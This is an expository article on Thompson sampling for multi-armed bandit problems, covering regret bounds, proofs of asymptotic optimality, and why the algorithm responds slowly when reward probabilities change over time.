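# Thompson sampling when reward distributions change over time

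## Bandit problems, Thompson sampling and rewards that change

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown at the start. It keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. This kind of task is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who can find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best only by playing them. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used the method, for uses such as advertising and recommendation. For yes/no payoffs with fixed probabilities, its losses grow as slowly as any algorithm's can. When the probabilities change, it reacts slowly because past data have narrowed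 its distributions.

Suppose a news site has three headlines for the same story and shows one of them to each visitor. Each visitor is a round, and each headline is an *arm*, one of the K options a learner can choose in each round. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. If visitors click on headline k with probability $\theta_k$, independently of one another, its reward is a *Bernoulli reward* (1 with some probability and 0 otherwise) with mean $\theta_k$. The total number of visitors is the *horizon*, T. An arm's *gap*, $\Delta_k$, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. If the three click probabilities are 6%, 5% and 2%, the second headline has a gap of 0.01 and the third a gap of 0.04.

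*Regret* is the expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^* - \theta_{A_t}\right] = \sum_{k}\Delta_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best arm's mean, $A_t$ is the arm the learner plays in round t, and $N_k(T)$ is the number of rounds in which it plays arm k. With 10,000 visitors, the best headline alone would bring in 600 clicks on average. A site that showed all three equally often would expect about 433 clicks, a regret of 167. A site that showed the second headline to 500 people, the third to 100 and the best to everyone else would have a regret of only 9. The site can't compute these figures because it doesn't know the click probabilities, so regret is a tool for people who analyse algorithms.

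The site learns only about the headline it shows. A greedy rule, which always shows the headline with the best estimated click rate so far, can therefore settle permanently on a worse one. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy algorithm on three arms with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, starting from an estimate of 0.5 for each, and it did not always end up on the best arm. If the worst arm gives a reward in each of the first two rounds, its estimate rises above 0.5. More plays bring the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the algorithm may never try the other two.

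### The algorithm for Bernoulli rewards

Thompson sampling needs two numbers per arm, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, which both start at 1. In each round:

1. For every arm, draw a value from the distribution Beta($\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$).
2. Play the arm with the highest draw.
3. If the reward is 1, add 1 to that arm's $\alpha$. If it is 0, add 1 to that arm's $\beta$. Leave the other arms' numbers as they are.

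The beta distribution is defined on the values from 0 to 1 and has density proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$. Beta(1,1) is flat, so at the start every click probability is equally plausible. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution narrows as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. Adding 1 to a count follows from Bayes' rule. If an arm's true mean is $x$, a success has probability $x$, so seeing a success multiplies the density by $x$ and raises the first exponent by one. A failure multiplies it by $1-x$ and raises the second exponent by one. The resulting distribution is the arm's *posterior*, which is the learner's probability distribution over the arm's mean reward, given the rewards seen so far.

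Here are three rounds with two headlines, A and B, and made-up draws.

| Visitor | Draw for A | Draw for B | Shown | Result | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | B | no click | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,2) |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | A | click | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,2) |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | B | click | Beta(2,1) | Beta(2,2) |

When the third visitor arrives, A has a posterior mean of 2/3 and B has 1/3, so a greedy rule would show A. Thompson sampling shows B with probability 1/6, the chance that a draw from Beta(1,2) exceeds a draw from Beta(2,1). In the table, it shows B and the visitor clicks, which raises the probability of showing B to the fourth visitor to 30%.

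Because the draws come from the posteriors, Thompson sampling plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The learner has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. The second and third arms both have an estimated mean of about 0.4, so a greedy algorithm would ignore them. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because there is good evidence that the second arm is worse than the first and almost none about the third. A common alternative, $\epsilon$-greedy, usually plays the greedy choice and otherwise picks an arm at random, so it would waste trials on the second arm by exploring it as often as the third.

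The algorithm draws a plausible click probability for each arm, not a plausible click. After a thousand trials, an arm gives nearly the same draw every time, even though each individual reward is still either 0 or 1.

William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments. He wanted to shift patients gradually towards the treatment that looked better, instead of using both equally up to some point and then dropping one. His rule gave each treatment a share of patients equal to the probability that it was the better one. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes a machine he built to make the random draws by rolling bearing balls in a folded cardboard box lid. He ran it four times on 40 imaginary patients, with one treatment that always failed and one that failed half the time. The treatment that always failed went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients.

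### How rewards change

Everything so far assumes that $\theta_k$ never moves. Real headlines go stale, and the readers at breakfast are not the readers at midnight.

Some changes are abrupt. A *breakpoint* is a round at which at least one arm's mean reward jumps, and $\Upsilon$ is the number of breakpoints. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, examined a log of Yahoo's front page, where the pool held between 19 and 25 articles and an article stayed in it for 17.9 hours on average. If the arms are slots on the page, each replacement of an article is a jump in one arm's mean. But counting jumps can overstate how hard the learner's problem is. In their model of such a page, every slot has the same small chance of getting a new article in each round. With 25 slots, about 25 replacements happen during an average article's lifetime, but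 by their formula the best slot changes slightly less than twice, because most articles that arrive or leave are not the best on the page.

Other changes are smooth. A standard model has each mean drift randomly while being pulled back towards a long-run average m:

$$\theta_{t+1} = m + \varphi\,(\theta_t - m) + \text{noise}$$

With $\varphi$ close to 1 the mean changes slowly, and with $\varphi = 0$ each round's mean is independent of the last. The noise can push the mean outside the range from 0 to 1, so researchers usually pair this model with rewards that follow a bell curve rather than with clicks. A different approach caps the total change in the arms' mean rewards over the horizon without specifying how they change. This cap is called the *variation budget*, V. If one headline's click rate falls from 6% to 2%, that uses 0.04 of the budget, whether the fall happens overnight or over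 a month.

The cause of the change also matters. In a *restless* bandit, a term from the mathematician Peter Whittle, the arms change whether or not the learner plays them. For example, breaking news makes a headline obsolete even if the site isn't showing it. In a *rested* bandit, an arm changes only when the learner plays it, as when regular readers tire of a headline they keep seeing. The learner can safely leave a rested arm alone because it will be the same on return, but an unplayed restless arm may become the best one without any sign of this in the learner's data. Min and Russo assume the restless case, in which the learner's actions don't influence how the environment evolves.

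Comparing a learner with the single best arm no longer makes much sense once the best arm can change. *Dynamic regret* compares it instead with the arm that is best in each round:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \theta_{t,k} - \theta_{t,A_t}\right]$$

Suppose headline A has a click probability of 6% for the first 5,000 visitors and 2% for the next 5,000, while headline B stays at 4% throughout. Either headline on its own earns 400 clicks. A site that showed A to everyone would therefore have no regret at all against the best single headline. Someone who switched at the right moment would earn 500, so the site's dynamic regret is 100. (With rested arms even this comparison gets murky, since which arm is best in a given round depends on what the learner has played before.)

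If the means keep changing unpredictably at a steady rate, every learner must keep using rounds to find out what has changed, so even the best learner's dynamic regret grows in proportion to T. Min and Russo therefore measure regret per round and ask how small it can be.

### When a bandit counts as non-stationary

Papers usually call a bandit *stationary* when its reward distributions stay fixed and *non-stationary* when they change from round to round. This definition works for most purposes, but Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, showed that it can put the same bandit in both categories. Their example has two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in every round. The second has a mean that a fair coin sets to either 0 or 1 before each round. Described this way, the second arm's distribution changes in about half of all rounds.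 But its rewards are independent fair coin flips, so it is just as accurate to say that the arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in every round, and no amount of play could distinguish the two descriptions.

Liu and colleagues therefore define the term through the rewards alone. A bandit is stationary if, for any sequence of arms, the joint distribution of the rewards from playing them is the same whichever distinct rounds the plays fall in. Otherwise it is non-stationary. By this definition, the two-armed example is stationary.

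The definition is closely related to *exchangeability*. A random sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Bruno de Finetti proved that infinite exchangeable sequences are the ones that arise from independent draws from a single fixed distribution, which may be unknown. The algorithm above needs only two counts per arm because the order of exchangeable rewards carries no information. Once rewards stop being exchangeable, a success from last month and a success from this morning are different evidence about the arm, but the counts treat them as the same.

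Liu and colleagues prove that a bandit is stationary exactly when a learner's experience of it is indistinguishable from that of some bandit with exchangeable rewards. The stationary bandit's own rewards need not be exchangeable, because a learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. Suppose two arms both pay 1 with probability 0.5, with separate coins deciding their rewards in odd rounds and one shared coin deciding both in even rounds. The pairs of rewards are not exchangeable, since odd and even rounds differ, but the bandit is stationary because a learner who sees one reward per round can't detect the difference.

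Min and Russo warn that probability theory uses the word differently. There, a *stationary process* is one in which the joint distribution of any stretch of rounds stays the same when the whole stretch is shifted in time. A stationary process can drive a non-stationary bandit. Suppose the coin that sets the earlier arm's mean to 0 or 1 is tossed again with probability only 0.1 in each round, and the mean otherwise carries over. The process is stationary, and rewards from consecutive rounds agree with probability 0.95 in round 5,000 just as in round 5. But rewards from rounds 100 apart agree with probability almost exactly 0.5. Because this probability depends on the spacing, the rewards are not exchangeable, and the bandit is non-stationary. In the probability theorist's sense, non-stationarity means that one can say in advance how rounds will differ, for example that click rates are lower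 at night. Min and Russo suggest that such predictable differences are often clearer as context, which is information the learner sees before choosing.

The coin example also shows a weakness in dynamic regret. When the coin is flipped again in every round, dynamic regret compares the learner with someone who sees each flip in advance, plays the second arm when its mean is 1 and the first arm otherwise, and earns 0.9 per round on average. Without that foresight, the best a learner can do is always play the first arm and earn 0.8 per round on average. So even the best possible learner has a dynamic regret of 0.1T. Liu and colleagues conclude that dynamic regret can make a good algorithm look bad, and benchmarks that assume this kind of foresight do deserve some suspicion when changes are very fast. The problem is much milder when the means stay the same long enough for a learner to find the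 best arm and benefit from it.

### Regret in each environment and regret on average

Regret guarantees also differ in which environments they cover. *Frequentist regret* is regret in one fixed environment, such as click probabilities of 6%, 5% and 2%. It is an expectation over the visitors' clicks and the algorithm's random draws, and a frequentist guarantee has to hold for every environment in some class. *Bayesian regret* also averages over environments. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) defines it by drawing the arms' means from a prior distribution before the first round and including that draw in the expectation.

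An algorithm's regret for one fixed set of arm means can look quite different from its regret averaged over many sets. Russo and colleagues plotted Thompson sampling's regret per round with the means fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and again averaged over means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Regret with the fixed means was lower in the early rounds, because picking the wrong arm loses little reward when the means are close. It was higher later, because arms with close means take longer to tell apart.

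A frequentist regret bound that holds uniformly over all environments is also a Bayesian bound, since an average can't exceed the maximum. But a Bayesian bound doesn't guarantee low regret in every environment. If an algorithm loses 1,000 clicks in one of a thousand equally likely environments and none in the rest, its Bayesian regret is 1 click, even though a site in that one environment loses 1,000. Bayesian guarantees also usually assume that the learner's prior is the distribution the environment was drawn from.

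When rewards change, the environment is the whole path of the mean rewards over time. In a frequentist analysis, the path is fixed in advance and unknown to the learner, and the bound must hold for every path with at most $\Upsilon$ breakpoints, or every path within a variation budget V. In a Bayesian analysis such as Min and Russo's, the path is random, and the learner knows the distribution it is drawn from but not the path itself. Thompson sampling with a Beta(1,1) prior can still be analyzed in the frequentist way, because the prior is then part of the algorithm and doesn't have to be a belief about the environment.

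## Why Thompson sampling is optimal when rewards stay fixed

Thompson published his rule in 1933, but whether its regret is as low as possible stayed an open question until 2012. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) established a lower limit on the regret of any sensible algorithm. Together, three papers from 2011 and 2012 showed that Thompson sampling reaches this limit for Bernoulli rewards. All of these papers assume that the arms' means never change.

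### How often a learner must play a worse arm

Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. Before the learner can safely drop the worse arm, it needs evidence that the arm's mean isn't really a little above 0.5, and only plays of that arm provide any. The number of plays this takes depends on how easily one can tell rewards with mean 0.4 from rewards with mean 0.5. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for Bernoulli rewards with means p and q is

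$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\big(\ln p-\ln q\big) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big)$$

Each reward from an arm with true mean p changes the odds that its mean is p rather than q, and kl(p,q) is the average increase in the logarithm of those odds. For the two arms here, kl(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 1.2 ≈ 0.0201. Each play of the worse arm therefore multiplies the odds by a geometric average of about 1.02, and the odds take about 457 plays to reach 10,000 to 1.

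Lai and Robbins proved, in effect, that the odds have to reach about T to 1 over T rounds. Their theorem covers *consistent* algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than $T^a$ for every a > 0, whatever the arms' means. For Bernoulli rewards, such an algorithm must satisfy, for every arm k whose mean is below the best mean $\theta^*$,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\theta_k,\theta^*)}$$

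Each of these plays costs the arm's gap, so the regret satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\Delta_k}{\mathrm{kl}(\theta_k,\theta^*)}$$

In the example with 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21, and 9.21/0.0201 gives about 457 plays of the worse arm. Each of these plays loses 0.1 in expected reward, so the regret is about 46. Over a million rounds, the number of plays rises only to about 686. Because the algorithm plays the worse arm so rarely, it would also be slow to detect an improvement in that arm.

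The consistency condition excludes rules such as always playing the first arm, which has no regret if that arm happens to be the best and a regret proportional to T otherwise. (Lai and Robbins themselves used the word "consistent" for a weaker property, that the average reward approaches the best mean.)

Their proof compares the real problem with an altered one that differs only in the worse arm's mean, which is slightly above 0.5. This arm is the best one in the altered problem, so a consistent algorithm must play it in nearly all rounds there, and the probability that the arm gets only a few hundred plays falls almost as fast as 1/T. Suppose that in the real problem the algorithm often plays this arm clearly fewer than ln T/kl times. With so few plays, the rewards almost never favor the real problem over the altered one by odds as high as T to 1. The arm would then get this few plays too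 often in the altered problem for the algorithm to be consistent. The argument needs fixed means because it treats all of the arm's rewards, early and late, as evidence about a single mean.

The argument also assumes that the learner doesn't know the best mean in advance. A learner who knew that the best arm's mean reward was exactly 0.5 could rule out the altered problem. Earlier researchers found policies that use this knowledge to keep regret below a fixed limit over any horizon, but *Bounded Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2013) proves that such policies must do worse than necessary when gaps are small.

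### Three proofs for Thompson sampling

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved the first logarithmic bound. For two arms with a gap of Δ between them,

$$R_T = O\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\Delta^3}\right)$$

and for K arms, numbered so that arm 1 is the only best one,

$$R_T \le O\left(\Big(\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}\Big)^2 \ln T\right)$$

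The O(·) notation omits a constant factor. In this bound, regret grows with T at the right rate, but the number multiplying ln T can be very large. For the three headlines with click rates of 6%, 5% and 2%, the squared sum is about 113 million, while the corresponding number in the lower bound is about 12.8.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, closed this difference. They proved that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C, which depends on ε and on the arms' means, such that

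$$R_T \le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{k:\,\theta_k\neq\theta^*}\frac{\Delta_k\,(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{\mathrm{kl}(\theta_k,\theta^*)} + C(\varepsilon,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)$$

As T grows, C and ln ln T become negligible next to ln T, leaving 1+ε times the lower bound. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, Thompson sampling's regret divided by ln T converges to the smallest possible value, which makes the algorithm *asymptotically optimal*.

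The improvement matters most when rewards are rare. UCB1, a popular competitor, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms that have been played less, and plays the arm with the highest total. For UCB1 and several similar algorithms, the guarantees limit plays of a worse arm to $(c/\Delta_k^2)\ln T$, with c above 2. When mean rewards are near one half, kl is about 2Δ² (0.0201 against 0.02 in the two-armed example), so these guarantees allow about four times as many plays as necessary. For headlines with click rates of 6% and 5%, they allow at least 20,000 ln T plays of the worse headline, while the lower bound is about 1,070 ln T. KL-UCB, which calculates the bonus from the divergence, had already removed this excess. Kaufmann and other co-authors had proved the same for Bayes-UCB, which uses a high quantile of each posterior.

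Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, then found a simpler proof of the optimal rate:

$$R_T \le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(\theta_k,\theta_1)}\Delta_k + O\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here the O(·) term treats the means and gaps as constants. The same method gave them a bound that doesn't involve the gaps at all:

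$$R_T \le O\left(\sqrt{KT\ln T}\right)$$

Regret bounds that depend on the gaps between the arms' means become useless when the gaps are tiny. With means of 0.5 and 0.499, the formula ln T/kl gives more than four million plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds, but playing that arm every round would give a regret of only 10. The gap-free bound comes from treating small and large gaps differently. Arms with gaps below $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$ add at most $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ to the regret in total, even if the learner plays nothing else. Every other arm adds on the order of ln T/Δ, where Δ is its gap. This is largest when the gap is at the threshold, and K such arms together add on the order of $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$.

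*Bandit theory part I* (2016) presents a result of Auer and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ on all problems at once. Thompson sampling's guarantee is therefore within a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible, a factor of about 3 for 10,000 rounds.

### Inside the proof

Agrawal and Goyal's simpler proof counts the rounds in which the learner plays a worse arm. Take the arms with means 0.5 and 0.4 again, and place two thresholds between the means, say 0.43 and 0.47. Whenever the learner plays the worse arm, one of three things is true:

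1. The arm's average reward so far is above 0.43.
2. The average is at most 0.43, but the draw from the posterior is above 0.47.
3. The average is at most 0.43 and the draw is at most 0.47, so the arm won only because the best arm's draw was low as well.

After n plays, the probability that an arm with mean 0.4 has an average reward above 0.43 is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(0.43,\,0.4)}$. Summing this bound over all n shows that the expected number of plays with such a misleadingly high average is at most about 540, however long the horizon. This step assumes fixed means, because an average of old rewards approaches the arm's current mean only if the old rewards had that mean too.

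High draws become rare as the posterior narrows. After n plays with an average reward of at most 0.43, a draw exceeds 0.47 with probability at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(0.43,\,0.47)}$. Once n passes ln T/kl(0.43, 0.47), this probability is below 1/T in each round, so such draws add at most one play on average over the whole horizon. This step does not require fixed means, because the width of a beta posterior depends only on the counts and shrinks in the same way whether or not the arm's true mean has moved.

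The logarithm in the regret bound comes from this second count. With thresholds of 0.43 and 0.47, the count is about 2,860 plays in 10,000 rounds, far more than the 457 in the lower bound. Moving the thresholds to 0.41 and 0.49 reduces it to about 715 but raises the allowance for misleading averages from 540 to about 4,800. That allowance doesn't grow with T, so for a long enough horizon the bound is smallest when the thresholds are very close to 0.4 and 0.5. The ε in the theorem measures how far the thresholds remain from those values.

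This leaves the rounds in which the best arm loses because its draw is low. Let p be the probability, given everything seen so far, that the best arm's draw exceeds 0.47. Agrawal and Goyal show that the chance of playing the worse arm in this way is at most (1−p)/p times the chance of playing the best arm in the same round. If p is 0.9, the learner makes at most one such play of the worse arm for every nine plays of the best arm, on average. The inequality holds in each round because of how the algorithm makes its draws, and it doesn't rely on fixed means.

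But it helps only if p gets close to 1, which requires the learner to play the best arm often enough. An unlucky start could prevent this. Suppose the best arm fails in each of its first ten plays. Its posterior is then Beta(1,11), and a draw exceeds 0.47 with probability $0.53^{11}$, less than one in a thousand. The inequality allows about 1,080 plays of the worse arm before the best arm gets its eleventh play. However, an arm with mean 0.5 fails ten times in a row with probability only 1/1,024, so this case adds about one play to the expected count. Agrawal and Goyal do this calculation for every possible number of successes and show that the total stays finite. This step relies most heavily on fixed means, because it requires the best arm's successes to follow a binomial distribution with a constant mean above the threshold.

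UCB1 avoids this difficulty because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing until the arm is played again. Thompson sampling has no such bonus. If the best arm has never been played, its draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so an arm whose posterior has settled at 0.4 beats it 40% of the time, even after a million plays.

Kaufmann and colleagues proved that for some exponent b between 0 and 1, the expected number of rounds t in which the best arm has had at most $t^b$ plays is finite, even over an infinite horizon. If the best arm had so few plays, there would have to be a long stretch of rounds without any. During that stretch its posterior doesn't change, so the algorithm keeps making independent draws from the same distribution. Meanwhile the worse arms collect plays until their draws stay close to their means. The stretch continues only if every draw for the best arm is low, which becomes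 very unlikely as the stretch gets longer. This argument also requires fixed means, so that the worse arms' draws settle around the right values and the best arm's posterior has a reasonable chance of producing a high draw.

### A Bayesian route to a similar guarantee

The proofs above hold for each fixed set of means. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, instead bounded Bayesian regret for a learner whose prior is the distribution that the means come from. Their argument is much shorter and relies on the *information ratio*:

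$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret in round } t)^2}{\text{information gained in round } t \text{ about which arm is best}}$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) glosses it as roughly the cost per bit of information. Information here means the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If A* is the best arm, the learner's initial uncertainty about its identity is

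$$H(A^*) = -\sum_{k}\mathbb{P}(A^*=k)\ln\mathbb{P}(A^*=k)$$

which is ln K when all K arms are equally likely to be the best, and 0 when the learner already knows the answer.

Thompson sampling learns something in any round where its expected regret is large. It plays each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, so its expected regret is large only if finding out that some likely arm is the best would greatly raise the learner's estimate of that arm's reward. That arm's rewards must then look quite different depending on whether it is the best, so playing it is informative. Russo and Van Roy use this to show that the information ratio $\Gamma_t$ is at most $2K\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures how widely rewards spread around their mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, so $\Gamma_t \le K/2$.

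It follows that the squared regret in each round is at most 2Kσ² times the information gained in that round. The learner can't gain more information about the best arm than it lacked at the start, so the squared regrets of all rounds add up to at most 2Kσ²H(A*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares. Therefore

$$R_T \le \sigma\sqrt{2KT\,H(A^*)}$$

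where $R_T$ is now Bayesian regret.

For three headlines that are equally likely to be the best and 10,000 visitors, the bound is about 128 clicks. If the site starts out 98% sure of one headline and gives the others 1% each, and these probabilities are right, the bound falls to about 41. The guarantees in the previous sections don't improve with prior knowledge because they assume a flat prior. But the Bayesian bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, much faster than $\ln T$, because it must hold for every prior, including those concentrated on problems with gaps so small that $T$ rounds are barely enough to detect them.

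The argument is also weaker when there are many arms. If a thousand headlines have nearly the same click rate, identifying the best one takes a lot of information, but a site can do well without identifying it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) tightens the bound in such cases by counting only the information needed for an approximate answer.

The argument relies on fixed mean rewards when it adds up information over rounds. The inequality for the information ratio concerns a single round and the learner's beliefs in that round. But the total information is at most H(A*) only if the best arm never changes, so that what the learner finds out about it stays true. Min and Russo later extended the argument to a best arm that changes.

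### Where the optimality stops

The lower bound and the matching upper bound apply as T goes to infinity, and they can be a poor guide to 10,000 rounds. For the three headlines, ln T/kl is about 9,830 plays of the second-best headline and 490 of the worst, or about 10,300 plays of worse headlines in a run with 10,000 visitors. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't constrain a run this short. With a million visitors, the formula gives a more plausible 14,700 plays of the second-best headline, or about 1.5% of the traffic.

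The constants in the upper bound are just as loose. In Kaufmann and colleagues' proof, a worse arm with a gap of 0.1 counts as well explored by round t after 3,200 ln t plays, which it can't reach before about round 33,000. Their theorem therefore guarantees very little about a run of 10,000 rounds. But in their simulations of that length with two arms, Thompson sampling ended with lower regret than KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB, both of which are also asymptotically optimal. It also did best in their simulations of 20,000 rounds with ten arms whose means were between 0.01 and 0.1. Some algorithms there had lower average regret than the formula in the lower bound, which is possible because the bound holds only asymptotically.

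The results also depend on the family of reward distributions. Lai and Robbins assume that the learner knows the form of the distribution but not its parameter, and the divergence in their bound is specific to that family. Kaufmann and colleagues' proof relies heavily on special properties of the beta distribution. For other rewards between 0 and 1, Agrawal and Goyal suggest converting each reward to a success or failure at random. After a reward of 0.7, for example, the learner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and counts heads as a success and tails as a failure. The probability of success equals the arm's mean reward, so all the guarantees for Bernoulli rewards still hold.

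But the coin toss discards information. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of exactly 0.5 and another always gives exactly 0.4. A learner that knew rewards never vary would need to play each arm only once. The version with coin tosses works from the same counts as in the Bernoulli problem, so it plays the worse arm hundreds of times.

### What the algorithm implicitly optimizes

Thompson sampling didn't come from an optimization problem. Thompson proposed a rule that seemed reasonable, and the regret proofs show that it works without identifying any quantity that it makes as large or as small as possible. Qu and colleagues found one. With two arms, let x be the expected reward in the next round, which depends on how the learner divides its probability between the arms. Thompson sampling chooses the x that minimizes

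$$\left(\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)] - x\right)^2 + \nu\,x \qquad\text{with}\qquad \nu = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big)$$

where the expectation and the covariance come from the current posteriors. The squared term is the square of the expected regret in the next round, and on its own it would lead to the greedy choice. The term νx penalizes greed. Its weight ν is large when the learner is unsure which arm is better and when a mistake would be costly, and it shrinks to zero as the doubt disappears.

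In the worked example of the algorithm, the two headlines have posteriors Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) when the third visitor arrives. The expected value of the better headline is 0.7 and ν is about 0.178, so the expression is smallest at x = 0.7 − 0.178/2 ≈ 0.611. Thompson sampling shows the leading headline five times in six, so its expected reward is the same value, 5/6 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.611. The greedy choice would have an expected reward of 0.667.

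This formulation allows Thompson sampling to be compared with a policy that looks ahead. Qu and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes the sum of squared expected regrets over an infinite horizon, the same sum that stays finite in the information-ratio argument. This policy minimizes an expression of the same form as Thompson sampling's, but its weight on x depends on whether exploring conflicts with earning. Thompson sampling's weight depends only on uncertainty, so it can explore when there is no reason to.

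Suppose the beliefs about two arms are bell curves, the first with mean 1 and variance 100 and the second with mean −1 and variance 0.01. The first arm has the higher expected reward, and it is the only one we still have much to learn about. Thompson sampling still plays the second arm about 42% of the time, because that is the probability that it is better.

In simulations with two Bernoulli arms and flat priors, the look-ahead policy had about 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. This is compatible with Thompson sampling's asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the growth of regret over very long horizons, but "optimal" describes its early behaviour poorly. Qu and colleagues also tried an improvement that needs less computation. It estimates Thompson sampling's future squared regret after each possible play, then chooses the probabilities that are best in the next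 round given those estimates. A single step of this improvement removed about 90% of the difference between Thompson sampling and the look-ahead policy.

Turning the exploration up or down doesn't work as a substitute. If one multiplies ν by any constant other than 1, there is some prior under which the algorithm commits permanently to one arm while the other may still be better.

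## Why it fails when rewards change

With fixed rewards, Thompson sampling does well because it soon plays worse arms very rarely and because a long record of rewards keeps its posterior for the best arm steady. Both become a problem when the mean rewards change. If the best arm declines, thousands of old rewards outweigh the new ones. The algorithm also misses improvements in worse arms because it hardly ever plays them.

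The two examples below quantify this approximately, because they replace random rewards with their averages and use the formula ln T/kl to estimate the number of plays of a worse arm.

### When the leading arm gets worse

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has 0.5. A has had 5,000 plays, with about 3,000 successes, and B has had about 420. Then A's mean drops to 0.3 while B stays at 0.5. After m more plays of A, its posterior mean is about

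$$\frac{3000+0.3\,m}{5000+m}$$

This falls to 0.5 when m = 2,500. Each of those 2,500 plays loses 0.2 in expected reward, for a total of about 500. By the same formula, a learner that started from scratch when the drop happened would play A only about 100 times in the next 5,000 rounds and lose about 20.

B's sample is sometimes higher than A's before A's posterior mean falls to 0.5, because B's posterior is about four times as wide as A's. After 1,000 more plays of A, A's posterior mean is 0.55 and B's sample is higher in about 2% of rounds. After 2,000 plays, A's posterior mean is 0.514 and B's sample is higher in about a quarter of rounds. Playing B in those rounds increases reward, since B is now the better arm. But it still takes 2,500 plays of A to bring A's posterior mean down to 0.5, because only plays of A change A's posterior. Those plays are spread over more rounds, so the two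 posterior means meet roughly 3,000 rounds after the drop. At that point the learner still plays A about half the time.

In general, if an arm has had n plays with mean p and then drops to p′, and its rival has mean q in between, the number of plays needed is

$$m = n\,\frac{p-q}{q-p'}$$

Each of these plays loses q − p′, so the loss up to that point is n(p − q), however large the drop. In the example this is 5,000 × 0.1 = 500, which equals how much more A had earned than B would have. A smaller drop, to 0.45, would take 10,000 plays to detect but cause the same loss of 500. The loss is proportional to n, so if the drop always comes halfway through the run, a run ten times as long loses about ten times as much.

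### When a neglected arm gets better

If the two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.4, Thompson sampling plays the worse arm about ln 5,000/kl(0.4, 0.6) = 8.52/0.0811 ≈ 105 times in the first 5,000 rounds. This count grows logarithmically, so plays of the worse arm become rarer over time. Around round t, they occur about once every 0.0811t rounds, or about once every 400 rounds near round 5,000.

Suppose the worse arm's mean jumps to 0.9 at this point. The learner then takes about 400 rounds on average to play that arm again, and a single success only moves its record from 42 out of 105 to 43 out of 106. The arm needs about 70 more plays, 63 of them successes, for its posterior mean to reach 0.6.

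The first of those 70 plays takes about 400 rounds to arrive, and the waits then get shorter. A success makes a draw above 0.6 about 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely, and a failure makes it 1.5 times less likely. With nine successes in ten plays, each play shortens the expected wait for the next by about a quarter, since 0.9/1.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75. The waits therefore add up to about 400/0.25 = 1,600 rounds, and three quarters of that time passes before the fifth play. Each round of waiting loses 0.3 in expected reward, so the delay loses nearly 500 in total.

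In a run this short, a real learner might have played the worse arm fewer than 105 times. Its posterior would then need fewer new plays to catch up, but the learner would still wait a long time for the first few. The wait also depends on when the change comes. At round 50,000, the learner would be trying the arm about once in 4,000 rounds.

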